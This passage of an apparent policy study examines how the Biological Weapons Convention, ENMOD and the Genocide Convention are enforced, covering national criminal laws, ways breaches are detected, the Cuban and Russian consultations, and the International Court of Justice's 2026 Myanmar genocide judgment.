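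Governments showed some interest in the draft. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union working group on international law in January 2002, and delegations agreed to take it back to their governments. In April 2002 the British government listed a criminal-law convention among 11 measures in a consultation paper on biological weapons, and in November the Foreign Office told Parliament that it was ready to see the draft taken forward. By 2004 several other European governments were considering it. A group of sponsors could then have taken it to the UN General Assembly's legal committee, but no treaty followed. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, which probably made a treaty seem less urgent, although the resolution did not oblige states to extradite or prosecute.

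### How many states have the laws

Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2004 that only a minority of states had passed criminal laws on these weapons. De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, found a clear increase in penal laws on biological weapons over 18 years, coinciding with Resolution 1540. The resolution probably contributed to the increase, though the timing does not prove it.

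The Biological Weapons Convention now has 190 parties, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, but no inspectorate to check their laws, and the 1540 committee relies on states' own reports. Firmer figures exist for the chemical treaty. The OPCW (2025) counted 130 of 193 parties with laws covering all the basic measures and 36 with laws covering some. The other 27 had passed no law or had not sent the information. About a third of the parties still lacked a complete set of laws on record nearly three decades after the treaty entered into force, even though the OPCW has a permanent staff to remind them. The share is probably higher for the biological treaty, which has no such organisation.

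Counts of national laws do not show whether a law has ever led to an investigation, whether the police know about it, whether a laboratory inspector has ever used it, or whether it applies to officials and to suspects from abroad. They also depend on accurate national records, and the OPCW partly blames poor national record-keeping for discrepancies in its own data. The counts are even harder to interpret for biological weapons, because rules on biological laboratories overlap with public health and safety law, as noted by CBW Events, which reports on meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. One state may therefore control its laboratories well under laws that never mention weapons, while another copies a model statute and does nothing more.

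Very few national criminal laws cover the acts that ENMOD prohibits. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken give two examples in *ENMOD*. A 2006 Uruguayan law makes it a war crime to use environmental modification techniques for hostile purposes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The quoted wording covers more than the treaty does, because it does not require the victim to be another state party. Article 431-5 of Senegal's penal code criminalizes the acts that ENMOD prohibits.

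Senegal passed Article 431-5 in 2007 as part of a reform made under pressure over Habré. The reform also gave Senegalese courts jurisdiction over foreigners who commit these crimes abroad, if the suspect comes under Senegalese jurisdiction or a victim lives in Senegal. Senegal's law on weather warfare is therefore wider than ENMOD requires, although the dispute that led to the reform was about torture in Chad. States may often fill such gaps this way, because it is easier to add other crimes when they are already reforming the law on one.

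### When the state is the offender

A government that has ordered a crime is unlikely to prosecute itself. In November 2026, for example, the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide and had failed to pass the necessary laws and to investigate and punish the crime, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The problem is worse for germ weapons. A large secret programme needs money and protection, which a government can provide most easily, so the duty to punish may work best against the least capable offenders.

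Trial abroad is one answer, and Habré's conviction shows that a former president can be tried this way. In 2022 a German court convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer, Anwar Raslan, of crimes against humanity while the government he had served was still in power. But both men had left their countries. Leaders who stay at home are beyond the reach of foreign courts, and the International Court of Justice held in 2002 that a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal trial in other states' courts.

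International courts do not have to respect every immunity that national courts do. Jean Kambanda, Rwanda's prime minister during the killings, pleaded guilty to genocide before the UN tribunal for Rwanda. The International Criminal Court can also try genocide, but generally only if the crime occurred on a member's territory or the suspect is a member's national. The Security Council can refer other cases, but any of its permanent members can veto a referral. A 2017 amendment added the use of biological weapons in war to the court's statute, for states that accept the amendment. Making or storing the weapons is not a separate crime, so the court could usually act only after an attack.

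A change of government can also open the way to prosecution. Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000, and the new Serbian authorities sent him to The Hague the following June. The record of prosecutions over germ weapons is much poorer. South Africa tried Wouter Basson, who had run the apartheid government's chemical and biological programme. The judge threw out several conspiracy charges because the planned killings were to take place abroad, and acquitted him of the rest in 2002. No one is publicly known to have stood trial over the far larger Soviet programme, although the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

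These replies make punishment possible, but it usually comes late and depends on politics. A programme that its government still protects may run for decades before any of its staff face a court.

### Whether prosecution deters

In Belgium v. Senegal the judges said that the duty to pass criminal laws has a "preventive and deterrent character", because a state with such laws is ready to act against offenders. The Harvard Sussex Program expected its draft to deter both officials and private offenders. Both claims are reasonable, but neither the judges nor the program gave data to support them.

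Data do exist on whether punishment deters violence against civilians. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink, 2010) compared 100 countries that had moved away from authoritarian rule or civil war. Prosecutions were followed by less repression, and the effect seemed to reach beyond the country that held the trials. *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, 2016) found that the court appears to deter some governments, as well as rebel groups that want to be seen as legitimate.

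Neither result is conclusive. Countries that put former torturers on trial may already be the ones where abuses are ending, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the trials from that trend. Tribunals have also clearly failed to deter some atrocities. Mladić's army took Srebrenica two years after the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was set up. The threat of trial can even do harm, since a leader who expects prison after leaving office has a reason to cling to power.

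These findings are hard to apply to secret weapons programmes. Too few programmes are known for statistical analysis, and nobody can count the ones that fear of prosecution prevented. Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which is low when nobody inspects. The threat of prosecution might still deter subordinates, even if a president feels safe. A programme needs microbiologists, engineers and equipment dealers, many of whom want to travel, publish and work abroad. An extradite-or-prosecute rule would put those plans at risk and might make recruitment harder. This is only a plausible guess so far, since no treaty has applied such a rule to people who make germ weapons.

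### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

States are now negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity that would combine the duties to prevent and punish with the fuller set of duties in the torture convention. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Unlike genocide, they require no intent to destroy a group and have no treaty of their own. Deliberately releasing a germ weapon on a city could qualify, but secretly producing one probably would not.

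The International Law Commission finished its draft articles on crimes against humanity in 2019. Pezzano (2026) explains in *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* that the Commission adopted the reasoning of the 2007 Bosnia judgment for the duty to prevent. The duty to punish requires states to criminalise the acts and to extradite or prosecute suspects. The draft also extends a state's jurisdiction to suspects whose only link to it is their presence in its territory. TRIAL International calls this "conditional universal jurisdiction" in *Towards a Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes against Humanity* (2024).

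The draft has no monitoring body. The Commission asked the UN Secretariat for a study of such bodies in other treaties, but decided against including one. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a lawyers' organisation, counts this among the most critical gaps in the text. Several governments, including France, Germany, Mexico and Algeria, have proposed adding one. The Nordic countries propose an expert committee that could act on well-founded indications of crimes. It could make a confidential inquiry if the state concerned agreed, or take the matter urgently to the UN General Assembly. Portugal wants an office within the UN Secretariat that could alert the Secretary-General, with an expert committee to follow under a later protocol. Under both plans, the new body could alert the UN without the accused state's consent. The Genocide Convention has no dedicated monitoring body that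 can do this.

Other proposals would weaken the duties. China, Iran and Russia want to add a reference to national law to the duty to prevent, which Pezzano thinks could be an attempt to narrow that duty. Iran would also replace the duty to cooperate on prevention with a clause under which states "may consider" cooperating. Japan would delete the general duty to prevent and punish, arguing that other articles already cover it.

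The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists more than 60 submissions, including ones from China, Russia and the United Kingdom but none from the United States. A preparatory committee will consider the compiled text in April 2027. According to Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025), the conference will meet for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029, so states will not decide for at least another two years whether anyone will monitor the treaty.

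## How breaches come to light without inspectors

Where a treaty has no inspectors, the first sign of a breach usually comes from an intelligence agency, an insider or the victims of an attack. The treaty's own procedures start only when a government formally raises its suspicion.

### National intelligence and satellites

Intelligence agencies look for breaches by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, tracking equipment purchases and photographing sites from above. They do not need the suspected state's permission, so it can obstruct them only by hiding its work better. But few states have agencies that can do this worldwide, and a government with evidence decides alone whether to share it. It may stay silent to protect a source or an ally. If it does make an accusation, other states usually cannot see the underlying intelligence and must decide whether to trust the accuser.

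Satellites help less with germ weapons than with missiles or reactors, because a factory that grows anthrax can look from above like one that makes vaccine. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, add that watching only the highest-security laboratories would not be enough, since a weapon could come from a less secure laboratory or a network of small ones. They would combine satellite images with other signs, such as unusual purchases, strange outbreaks and a sudden burden on hospitals. Each of these signs has many innocent causes, so an analyst would need several at once.

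Even a clear photograph needs interpretation. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite images of trucks at an Iraqi munitions site and said that Iraq was hiding banned weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors then working in Iraq, told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine. The Council heard this second opinion only because inspectors were in the country. After the invasion, American search teams found no militarily significant stocks.

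Without inspectors, a mistaken accusation can last for years. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to its allies in South-East Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft. According to *The Yellow Rain Affair*, a later review of the evidence, the American investigators used unreliable methods to question witnesses, did poor laboratory work and withheld contrary findings. Independent scientists found that samples of the yellow spots were bee droppings, but the US government never withdrew the charge.

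Another error is to treat the ability to make a weapon as a sign that a state is making one. In 2002 the American official John Bolton said the United States believed Cuba had at least a limited research effort on offensive germ weapons (Brugger 2002). Four years earlier, the Pentagon's intelligence agency had said only that Cuba's laboratories could support such a programme. Any country with a good vaccine industry has the same potential, and NTI, an American non-proliferation group, found nothing damning in the earlier assessment.

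### Defectors and whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal the purpose of a laboratory's work, which photographs cannot show. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme after intelligence agencies had missed most of it. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then gave UN inspectors a large collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. The inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit producing the agents, and they could compare its new claims with what they knew.

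Other insiders speak out at home. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov wrote in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 that his country had secretly developed a new class of nerve agent. The authorities jailed him and tried him in secret, then dropped the case in 1994. The Biological Weapons Convention, ENMOD and the Genocide Convention do not protect people who do this, and none of them provides an office to receive their reports.

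A state can keep insiders quiet with secrecy laws and threats to their families, or by telling each worker very little. Insiders also lie. An Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, codenamed "Curveball", claimed to have worked on germ factories mounted on trucks. American agencies relied on German summaries of his interviews, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council. The engineer admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.

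### The yearly reports on biological activities

The Biological Weapons Convention has one regular source of information, the confidence-building measures that its parties agreed in 1986. Every party is supposed to report by 15 April each year on the previous calendar year. The six reporting forms cover high-security laboratories and biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication policy, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The parties last expanded the measures substantially in 1991.

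More parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are submitting confidence-building reports. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) lists 106 reports for 2023 and 113 for 2024, when about 60 per cent of the parties submitted one. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's small support unit, told a meeting in August 2025 that 102 had already arrived that year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. The United Nations' transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), shows that only 67 of these met the April deadline. The number of parties that had never submitted a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35.

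Countries may submit more reports without anyone studying them. About 65 per cent of the reports sent in 2025 were open only to other parties, so independent researchers could not read them. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled around 60 national officials who deal with the treaty. Fifty-nine per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. The sample was small and not strictly representative, but these officials are the people most likely to read the reports.

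The reports may also be inaccurate. Many of the officials who compile them have no legal power to demand information from laboratories or other ministries, so a government can send a false report without knowing it. A government can also lie, as the Soviet Union did when it filed reports in the late 1980s while its secret programme was running. Shearer, Potter and colleagues list restricted access, a lack of analysis, and doubts about completeness and accuracy among the limits on the system's value. Feakes told the parties that the system's designers never meant it to assess compliance.

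The reports may still help modestly. To fill in the forms, a ministry has to find out which laboratories it has. Other states can ask about specific changes from one year to the next, and foreign intelligence agencies can compare a state's report with what they already know. None of this requires the reporting state to answer questions or let anyone visit.

### Consultation and the crop pest in Cuba

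A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that cannot settle a suspicion privately can request a formal consultative meeting under Article V. Under rules the parties agreed in 1991, an informal meeting on the arrangements follows within 30 days of the request and the formal meeting within 60. The accused state cannot prevent the meeting, but the parties decide by consensus, so the accused or any of its allies can block a finding.

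Cuba was the first to use the procedure. In October 1996 an American aircraft of a type used for crop-dusting crossed the island on an authorised flight to Colombia, and the crew of a Cuban airliner reported a mist coming from it. Farmers then noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages vegetables. In April 1997 Cuba formally accused the United States of biological warfare (Zanders, 2022, *Treaties are Like Roses*).

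In February 1997 US diplomats told Cuba that the pilot had used a smoke generator to show the airliner where he was, and that no fluid had left the aircraft. This account appears in Cuba's chronology, which The Militant, an American socialist newspaper, reprinted. In August a US spokesman said that the aircraft carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). An entomologist told the newspaper that the insect was widespread in the Caribbean and Central America, so it could have reached Cuba without help.

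*Cuba BW allegations* reported at the time that 75 parties attended the meeting in Geneva on 25–27 August. The chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said that both the flight and the infestation were real but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, delegates saw no need for a field investigation at that stage and asked six diplomats to try to clarify the matter by the end of the year.

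Of the ten governments that gave their views on the evidence, eight found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam said they could not draw definite conclusions, as the journalist Juan Tamayo later reported. In December 1997 Soutar wrote that the parties had reached no definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. If entomologists had visited early, they might have traced where the infestation started and how it spread.

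Outsiders could not judge the case either because, according to Think Global Health, the parties published the consultation's report on procedure but not its report on substance. The accusation was probably false, but the procedure did not clearly acquit the United States, and Cuba remained free to repeat the charge.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The second formal consultation came 25 years later, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had for years made low-level accusations about American-funded biological work there. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia escalated these accusations after February 2022, using documents that it said came from captured laboratories. Russia asked for a consultative meeting on 29 June.

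The meeting opened on 26 August and did its main work from 5 to 9 September, with 89 parties present. In a United Nations (2022) working paper, Russia said it had over two thousand pages of documents on research in 46 Ukrainian laboratories. It argued that Ukraine held pathogens of types and in quantities that peaceful work could not explain. Ukraine and the United States answered over two days, and 42 parties then made statements. The United Nations' *BWC Formal Consultative Meeting Final report* (2022) records that "no consensus was reached."

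Most governments rejected the accusations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* reports that eight states gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many backed the accused. Delegates met in private and kept no summary records, but states could publish their papers, so outsiders could examine far more of the evidence than in 1997.

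Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Russia's ambassador pointed to vials of cholera and anthrax in an Odesa institute and to research on diseases that migrating birds and bats carry. The American ambassador replied that public health laboratories routinely study such animals. The same samples and research could fit either description, so documents alone seldom settle a case about biology.

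Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. According to the UN's account of the meeting, he added that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Article VI does not specify what kind of investigation the Council may start, and the parties have never agreed a procedure for one.

Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Security Council members, which would report by 30 November. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Such a resolution needs nine votes, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explained beforehand. Even with nine, the proposal would have been vetoed, because the three votes against came from permanent members.

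The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records the abstaining governments' reasons. Several said that Russia had produced no credible evidence. Mexico added that no commission could finish in 28 days. Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on when and how the Council should investigate. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any investigation, but it had also said that only further assessment by relevant institutions could settle the question.

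The Council was probably right to reject the proposal, because a commission of governments, including Russia and the United States, would have been a poor substitute for scientists. But Council members could judge the evidence only by reading it and deciding whom to believe, and they would have had to judge a true complaint the same way. China and Russia could also say afterwards that the accused had left questions unanswered. Ukraine could not invite a standing inspectorate whose findings might have cleared it.

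The quarrel has continued in the treaty's other meetings. Russia has pressed the parties to consider its proposal that states declare military laboratories abroad in their yearly reports, and the matter was still unresolved in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A single state can also block more routine discussion. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that Russian objections over the role of observers had reduced the parties' annual meetings since 2022 to formalities.

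### The experts' committee under ENMOD

ENMOD offers a step between consultation and the Security Council. Any party may ask for a Consultative Committee of Experts, and the UN Secretary-General must convene it within a month. As UNODA notes, the Secretary-General chairs the committee. Each party may appoint one expert to it.

The committee's job is to establish facts and give expert views. Its members can ask states and international organisations for information through the chair, but they cannot enter a country without permission. They do not vote on matters of substance, so their summary must include every view the experts presented. No state can veto the request, but an accused state can appoint an expert who disputes the evidence, and the committee cannot overrule that expert.

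No party has ever asked for a committee. The American cloud seeding over South-East Asia suggests how hard a committee's work would be. Monsoon rains vary widely from year to year, so experts with only rainfall records would have struggled to show that anyone had altered the rainfall. Flight logs or a pilot's testimony would have proved it, but the United States held the logs and had ordered the pilots to keep quiet.

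### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate a reported chemical or biological attack. This power grew out of the yellow rain dispute. In 1980 the General Assembly asked for an investigation, but the experts could not get into the countries where the attacks had allegedly happened. They interviewed refugees across the border and reached no firm conclusion. In 1982 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate future reports and to keep lists of experts and laboratories ready.

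During the war between Iran and Iraq, Iran let in UN specialists in March 1984. They examined patients, took samples from an unexploded bomb, and found mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. In November 1987 the UN General Assembly confirmed that any member state could ask for an investigation. The following year the Security Council encouraged the Secretary-General to carry out such investigations promptly. The Secretary-General can therefore start one without a Council vote, but the state where the attack happened can still refuse to let the team in.

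Syria's government asked the UN to investigate in March 2013, the day after an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Britain and France wanted the investigation to cover other incidents as well, which they blamed on the government. Syria and the UN argued about access for months, and the team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström didn't reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying nerve agent struck the Ghouta suburbs, a short drive away.

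The UN team entered Ghouta on 26 August 2013, after gunmen had fired on one of its vehicles. It interviewed survivors and collected blood, soil and rocket fragments. On 16 September it reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. It did not say who had fired them, because its mandate covered only whether anyone had used chemical weapons. The report came less than four weeks after the attack, but the team would probably have arrived much later if it had not already been in Damascus.

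A germ attack would be harder to investigate. People may fall ill days or weeks after exposure, and doctors may at first take the outbreak for a natural one. Sellström's team included inspectors from the OPCW, but there is no comparable organisation for biological weapons, so the Secretary-General relies on experts and laboratories that states nominate.

The Secretary-General's mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so a state can develop and store germ weapons for decades without giving the Secretary-General grounds to send investigators. Russia's 2022 complaint against Ukraine and the United States concerned research and stockpiles, so the mechanism could not have settled it. Both countries denied the charge, and most governments believed them.

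### What each source can detect, and how quickly

| Source | Research | Production and stockpiling | Use | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and satellites | Rarely, mostly through informants | Sometimes, through purchases, messages or large sites | Often | Days for a large attack, years for a hidden programme |
| Defectors and whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whenever someone decides to talk |
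| Yearly reports under the biological treaty | Only what the state admits | Only what the state admits | Unusual outbreaks, if the state reports them | About 4 to 16 months after the activity |
| Consultative meeting | Parties can discuss it but not inspect | The same | The same | Ten weeks from request to final report in 2022 |
| Complaint to the Security Council | If the Council orders an investigation | The same | The same | Nine days from complaint to vote in 2022; no investigation has ever followed |
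| ENMOD experts' committee | ENMOD does not ban it | ENMOD does not ban it | Yes, if states supply the data | One month to convene; never used |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | No | No | Yes, with access to the site | Under four weeks for Ghouta, after five months of waiting to enter Syria |

Of the sources in the table, only intelligence agencies and insiders regularly uncover research or production that a state wants to hide. The formal procedures depend on them for a first suspicion and can test their information only after an attack. A government that learned of a secret laboratory from a defector could probably bring the case to the Security Council within weeks. But it would have much the same kind of evidence that Russia brought in 2022, papers and testimony that other governments cannot check.

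## Bringing a breach to court

Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine ended with a vote by governments because the Biological Weapons Convention provides no court. By contrast, a party to the Genocide Convention can take its complaint to the International Court of Justice. The fullest example is The Gambia v. Myanmar, which began in November 2019 and led to a judgment on 19 November 2026, the first in which the court held a state responsible for committing genocide.

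The case concerned the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State in western Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security posts. Myanmar's military launched what it called clearance operations the same day. According to *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a note by the law firm Aceris Law, the operations involved killings, widespread sexual violence and the destruction of villages, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

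The Gambia is a small West African country with no direct link to these events. Its justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked at the UN tribunal for Rwanda, and he visited the refugee camps in 2018. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 mostly Muslim states, backed the lawsuit.

In January 2020 the court unanimously ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while the case continued, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Myanmar also had to preserve evidence and report regularly on what it was doing. It sent 12 reports, according to Eurasia Review's *Genocide Against The Rohingya*. The Genocide Convention does not require states to submit such reports, so Myanmar's duty to report came from the lawsuit.

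### Article IX and the states that reject it

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can consent in advance by joining a treaty with a clause that gives the court jurisdiction, such as Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Under Article IX, either side can bring the court a dispute about the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment, expressly including disputes over a state's responsibility for genocide. Myanmar had been a party since 1956, so The Gambia did not need further consent from the government it was accusing.

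A state can opt out of Article IX by making a reservation, which means declaring, when it joins the treaty, that it does not accept that article. In 2006 the court upheld Rwanda's reservation to Article IX and dismissed a case brought by the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It reasoned that such a reservation excludes only a way of settling disputes and leaves the state's duties under the treaty intact. In May 2025 it removed Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates from its list because the Emirates had also made a reservation to Article IX. Sudan had accused the Emirates of arming a militia that was killing the Masalit people of Darfur, but the court did not assess the evidence.

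China and the United States also have reservations to Article IX. The American reservation requires specific US consent in each case. Both have the same duties to prevent and punish genocide as any other party, but no state can sue them under the convention without their agreement.

A reservation also limits the state that made it, because a state it sues can invoke the reservation in return. Bangladesh, which took in the refugees, accepts the court's jurisdiction under Article IX only if every party to the dispute consents, so it would probably have needed Myanmar's consent to sue. Myanmar's own reservations concerned other articles. It argued that one of them, to the article on asking UN organs to act, also barred the case, but the judges unanimously rejected this argument in July 2022.

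### Suing without an injury

Article IX gave the court power over the dispute, but The Gambia still had to show it was entitled to bring the claim. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no harm and that only an injured state could sue. The court rejected the objection by 15 votes to 1, with Judge Xue Hanqin dissenting. It applied the rule from Belgium v. Senegal and held that any party to the Genocide Convention may complain of a breach.

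The judges added that victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state. If only the victims' own government could sue, the accused state would in those cases have to sue itself. The judges also held that Bangladesh's reservation did not affect the rights of other parties.

Myanmar also argued that The Gambia was a front for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot sue because only states can appear before the court. The International Court of Justice (2022) found that The Gambia had brought the case in its own name over its own rights, and that support from an organisation did not change this. Myanmar's last objection was that no dispute had existed when The Gambia filed its claim. The Gambia had sent a diplomatic note on 11 October 2019 accusing Myanmar of breaking the convention, and sued a month later after receiving no answer. Because Myanmar's silence followed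 public accusations and UN reports, the court treated it as part of the evidence that Myanmar rejected the charge.

The 2022 ruling makes it much easier to sue over a crime against a state's own people. But a lawsuit still requires a government willing to spend years on the case and accept damage to its diplomatic relations. Victims will get no hearing if no government volunteers.

### What The Gambia had to prove

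The court required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide and for the other acts on the convention's list, such as incitement. For claims that a state had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the charge. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic considers the standard for genocide practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

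Intent is the hardest element to prove, because a government that means to destroy a group seldom says so in writing. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) describes the test from earlier cases. Unless the claimant can prove a general plan, the court will infer intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The evidence met this test only for Srebrenica in Bosnia v. Serbia, and not at all in Croatia v. Serbia, decided in 2015. Critics have long said that such a test makes genocide almost impossible to prove.

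The Gambia also had to establish what had happened in villages that independent investigators could not visit. At the hearings in January 2026, it called three witnesses and one expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to *ICJ*, a page on the case by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). These few people could describe only a small part of a campaign that affected hundreds of villages, so most of the evidence had to come from other sources.

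### UN investigators in place of inspectors

In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the judges could rely on the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had already tried many of the people involved. No criminal court had done this for Myanmar. The evidence in the Myanmar case came mainly from two bodies created by the UN Human Rights Council, an elected group of 47 states.

The first was the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which the council set up in March 2017, before the worst of the violence. Myanmar refused to let it in. Its investigators interviewed refugees in Bangladesh and elsewhere and compared their accounts with satellite images and other records. The mission needed "reasonable grounds" to believe a fact before reporting it, a much lower standard than the court's.

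The second was the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), created in 2018 to collect and preserve evidence for future trials. It works to the standards of criminal courts, but it cannot prosecute anyone, and it needs permission to enter Myanmar.

The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has 54 paragraphs on questions of proof, 24 of them about outside fact-finders. The judges treated the factual findings of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar as generally reliable, despite its lower standard of proof, because its methods were rigorous and it had checked accounts against each other. They also gave considerable weight to material from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). Aceris Law reports that they gave no weight to either body's legal conclusions, so the court alone had to decide whether genocide had occurred.

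The two bodies did part of a monitoring body's work, but they differed from an inspectorate. The Human Rights Council created them for one country after fears about it had arisen, and could have voted against creating them. The bodies had no right of entry, but they could reconstruct what had happened because hundreds of thousands of witnesses had escaped across a border.

Myanmar's refusal to cooperate helped The Gambia. The court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar controlled the relevant information, had shut out investigators, or had failed to look into matters it alone could know. The idea goes back to the court's 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, where the claimant could not investigate on another state's territory. For example, if satellite images show a burned village, survivors describe soldiers setting the fires, and the army holds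 the patrol records but produces none, a judge may more readily conclude that soldiers burned the village.

This method still requires some initial evidence. Myanmar did not have to prove its innocence, and the court did not treat a closed border as proof of genocide. A state that keeps investigators out and leaves no survivors or satellite traces could avoid a finding against it.

### Genocide and the question of intent

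The court ruled separately on six matters. The votes in the table come from *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment.

| Claim | What the court looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | Listed acts, committed with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part | Breach, 9 to 6 |
| Failing to prevent genocide | A known or knowable serious risk, and a failure to use the state's influence | Breach, 9 to 6 |
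| Failing to investigate and punish | Reasonable grounds to suspect the crimes, and no adequate response | Breach, 11 to 4 |
| Failing to legislate | No adequate national law against genocide | Breach, 14 to 1 |
| Failing to preserve evidence | Conduct that broke the order of January 2020 | Breach |
| Inciting private persons to genocide | Direct and public incitement | Rejected, 14 to 1 |

The Gambia alleged four of the five kinds of genocidal act listed in the Genocide Convention. The judges found that Myanmar's forces and other state bodies had committed three of them: killing members of the group, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. They did not find it conclusively proved that Myanmar had committed the fourth, imposing living conditions designed to destroy the group.

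The court considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, though it did not fix a total. It examined three villages in detail, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, then looked for common features elsewhere. About 392 villages had been wholly or partly destroyed. Nobody disputed that Myanmar was responsible for its soldiers' conduct, the point on which Bosnia's main claim against Serbia had failed.

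The intent had to concern the whole group or a substantial part of it. About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine before the operations, and the court held that their number alone made them a substantial part of Myanmar's Rohingya. To decide what the army intended, the judges considered the operations and their background, including laws that denied citizenship and restricted marriage, hate speech by the military, how soldiers selected Rohingya villages, the treatment of women and children, and the settlement of other communities on the cleared land.

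Myanmar offered other explanations for the violence, including a fight against insurgents. The court accepted that the insurgent attacks had happened. But its president, Iwasawa Yuji, said that executing men and boys, targeting babies and attacking fleeing people "are not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", as WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports. Collective punishment did not explain the violence either. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* quotes him as saying it "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population".

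The judges also held that an intent to destroy a group can exist alongside another aim. An army may want both to defeat rebels and to destroy the group they belong to, so a real insurgency is not a complete defence. The claimant must still show that the evidence cannot reasonably be explained without the intent to destroy.

### The six dissenters

Six judges wrote a joint dissent: Julia Sebutinde, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress. They accepted that Myanmar's forces had seriously violated human rights. But they thought genocide was not the only reasonable inference, because two other aims, driving the Rohingya out and punishing them collectively, could each reasonably explain the violence.

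The dissenters also accused the majority of keeping the strict test in name but weakening it in practice. They said the majority had added together many facts about discrimination, hate speech and displacement, none of which was itself genocide, until the total seemed conclusive. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Milanovic adds that the dissenters thought the majority had read the word "destroy" somewhat flexibly. They believed the investigators' evidence did not establish genocidal intent even if every fact in it was true.

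The majority answered that the background facts were evidence of purpose. The judges used expulsion and discrimination to understand why soldiers had killed and raped, without reclassifying either as genocide. They also rejected a requirement that a claimant first identify one uniform pattern of conduct. They held that a group can be destroyed without most of its members dying. The convention supports this reading, since its list of genocidal acts includes taking a group's children away.

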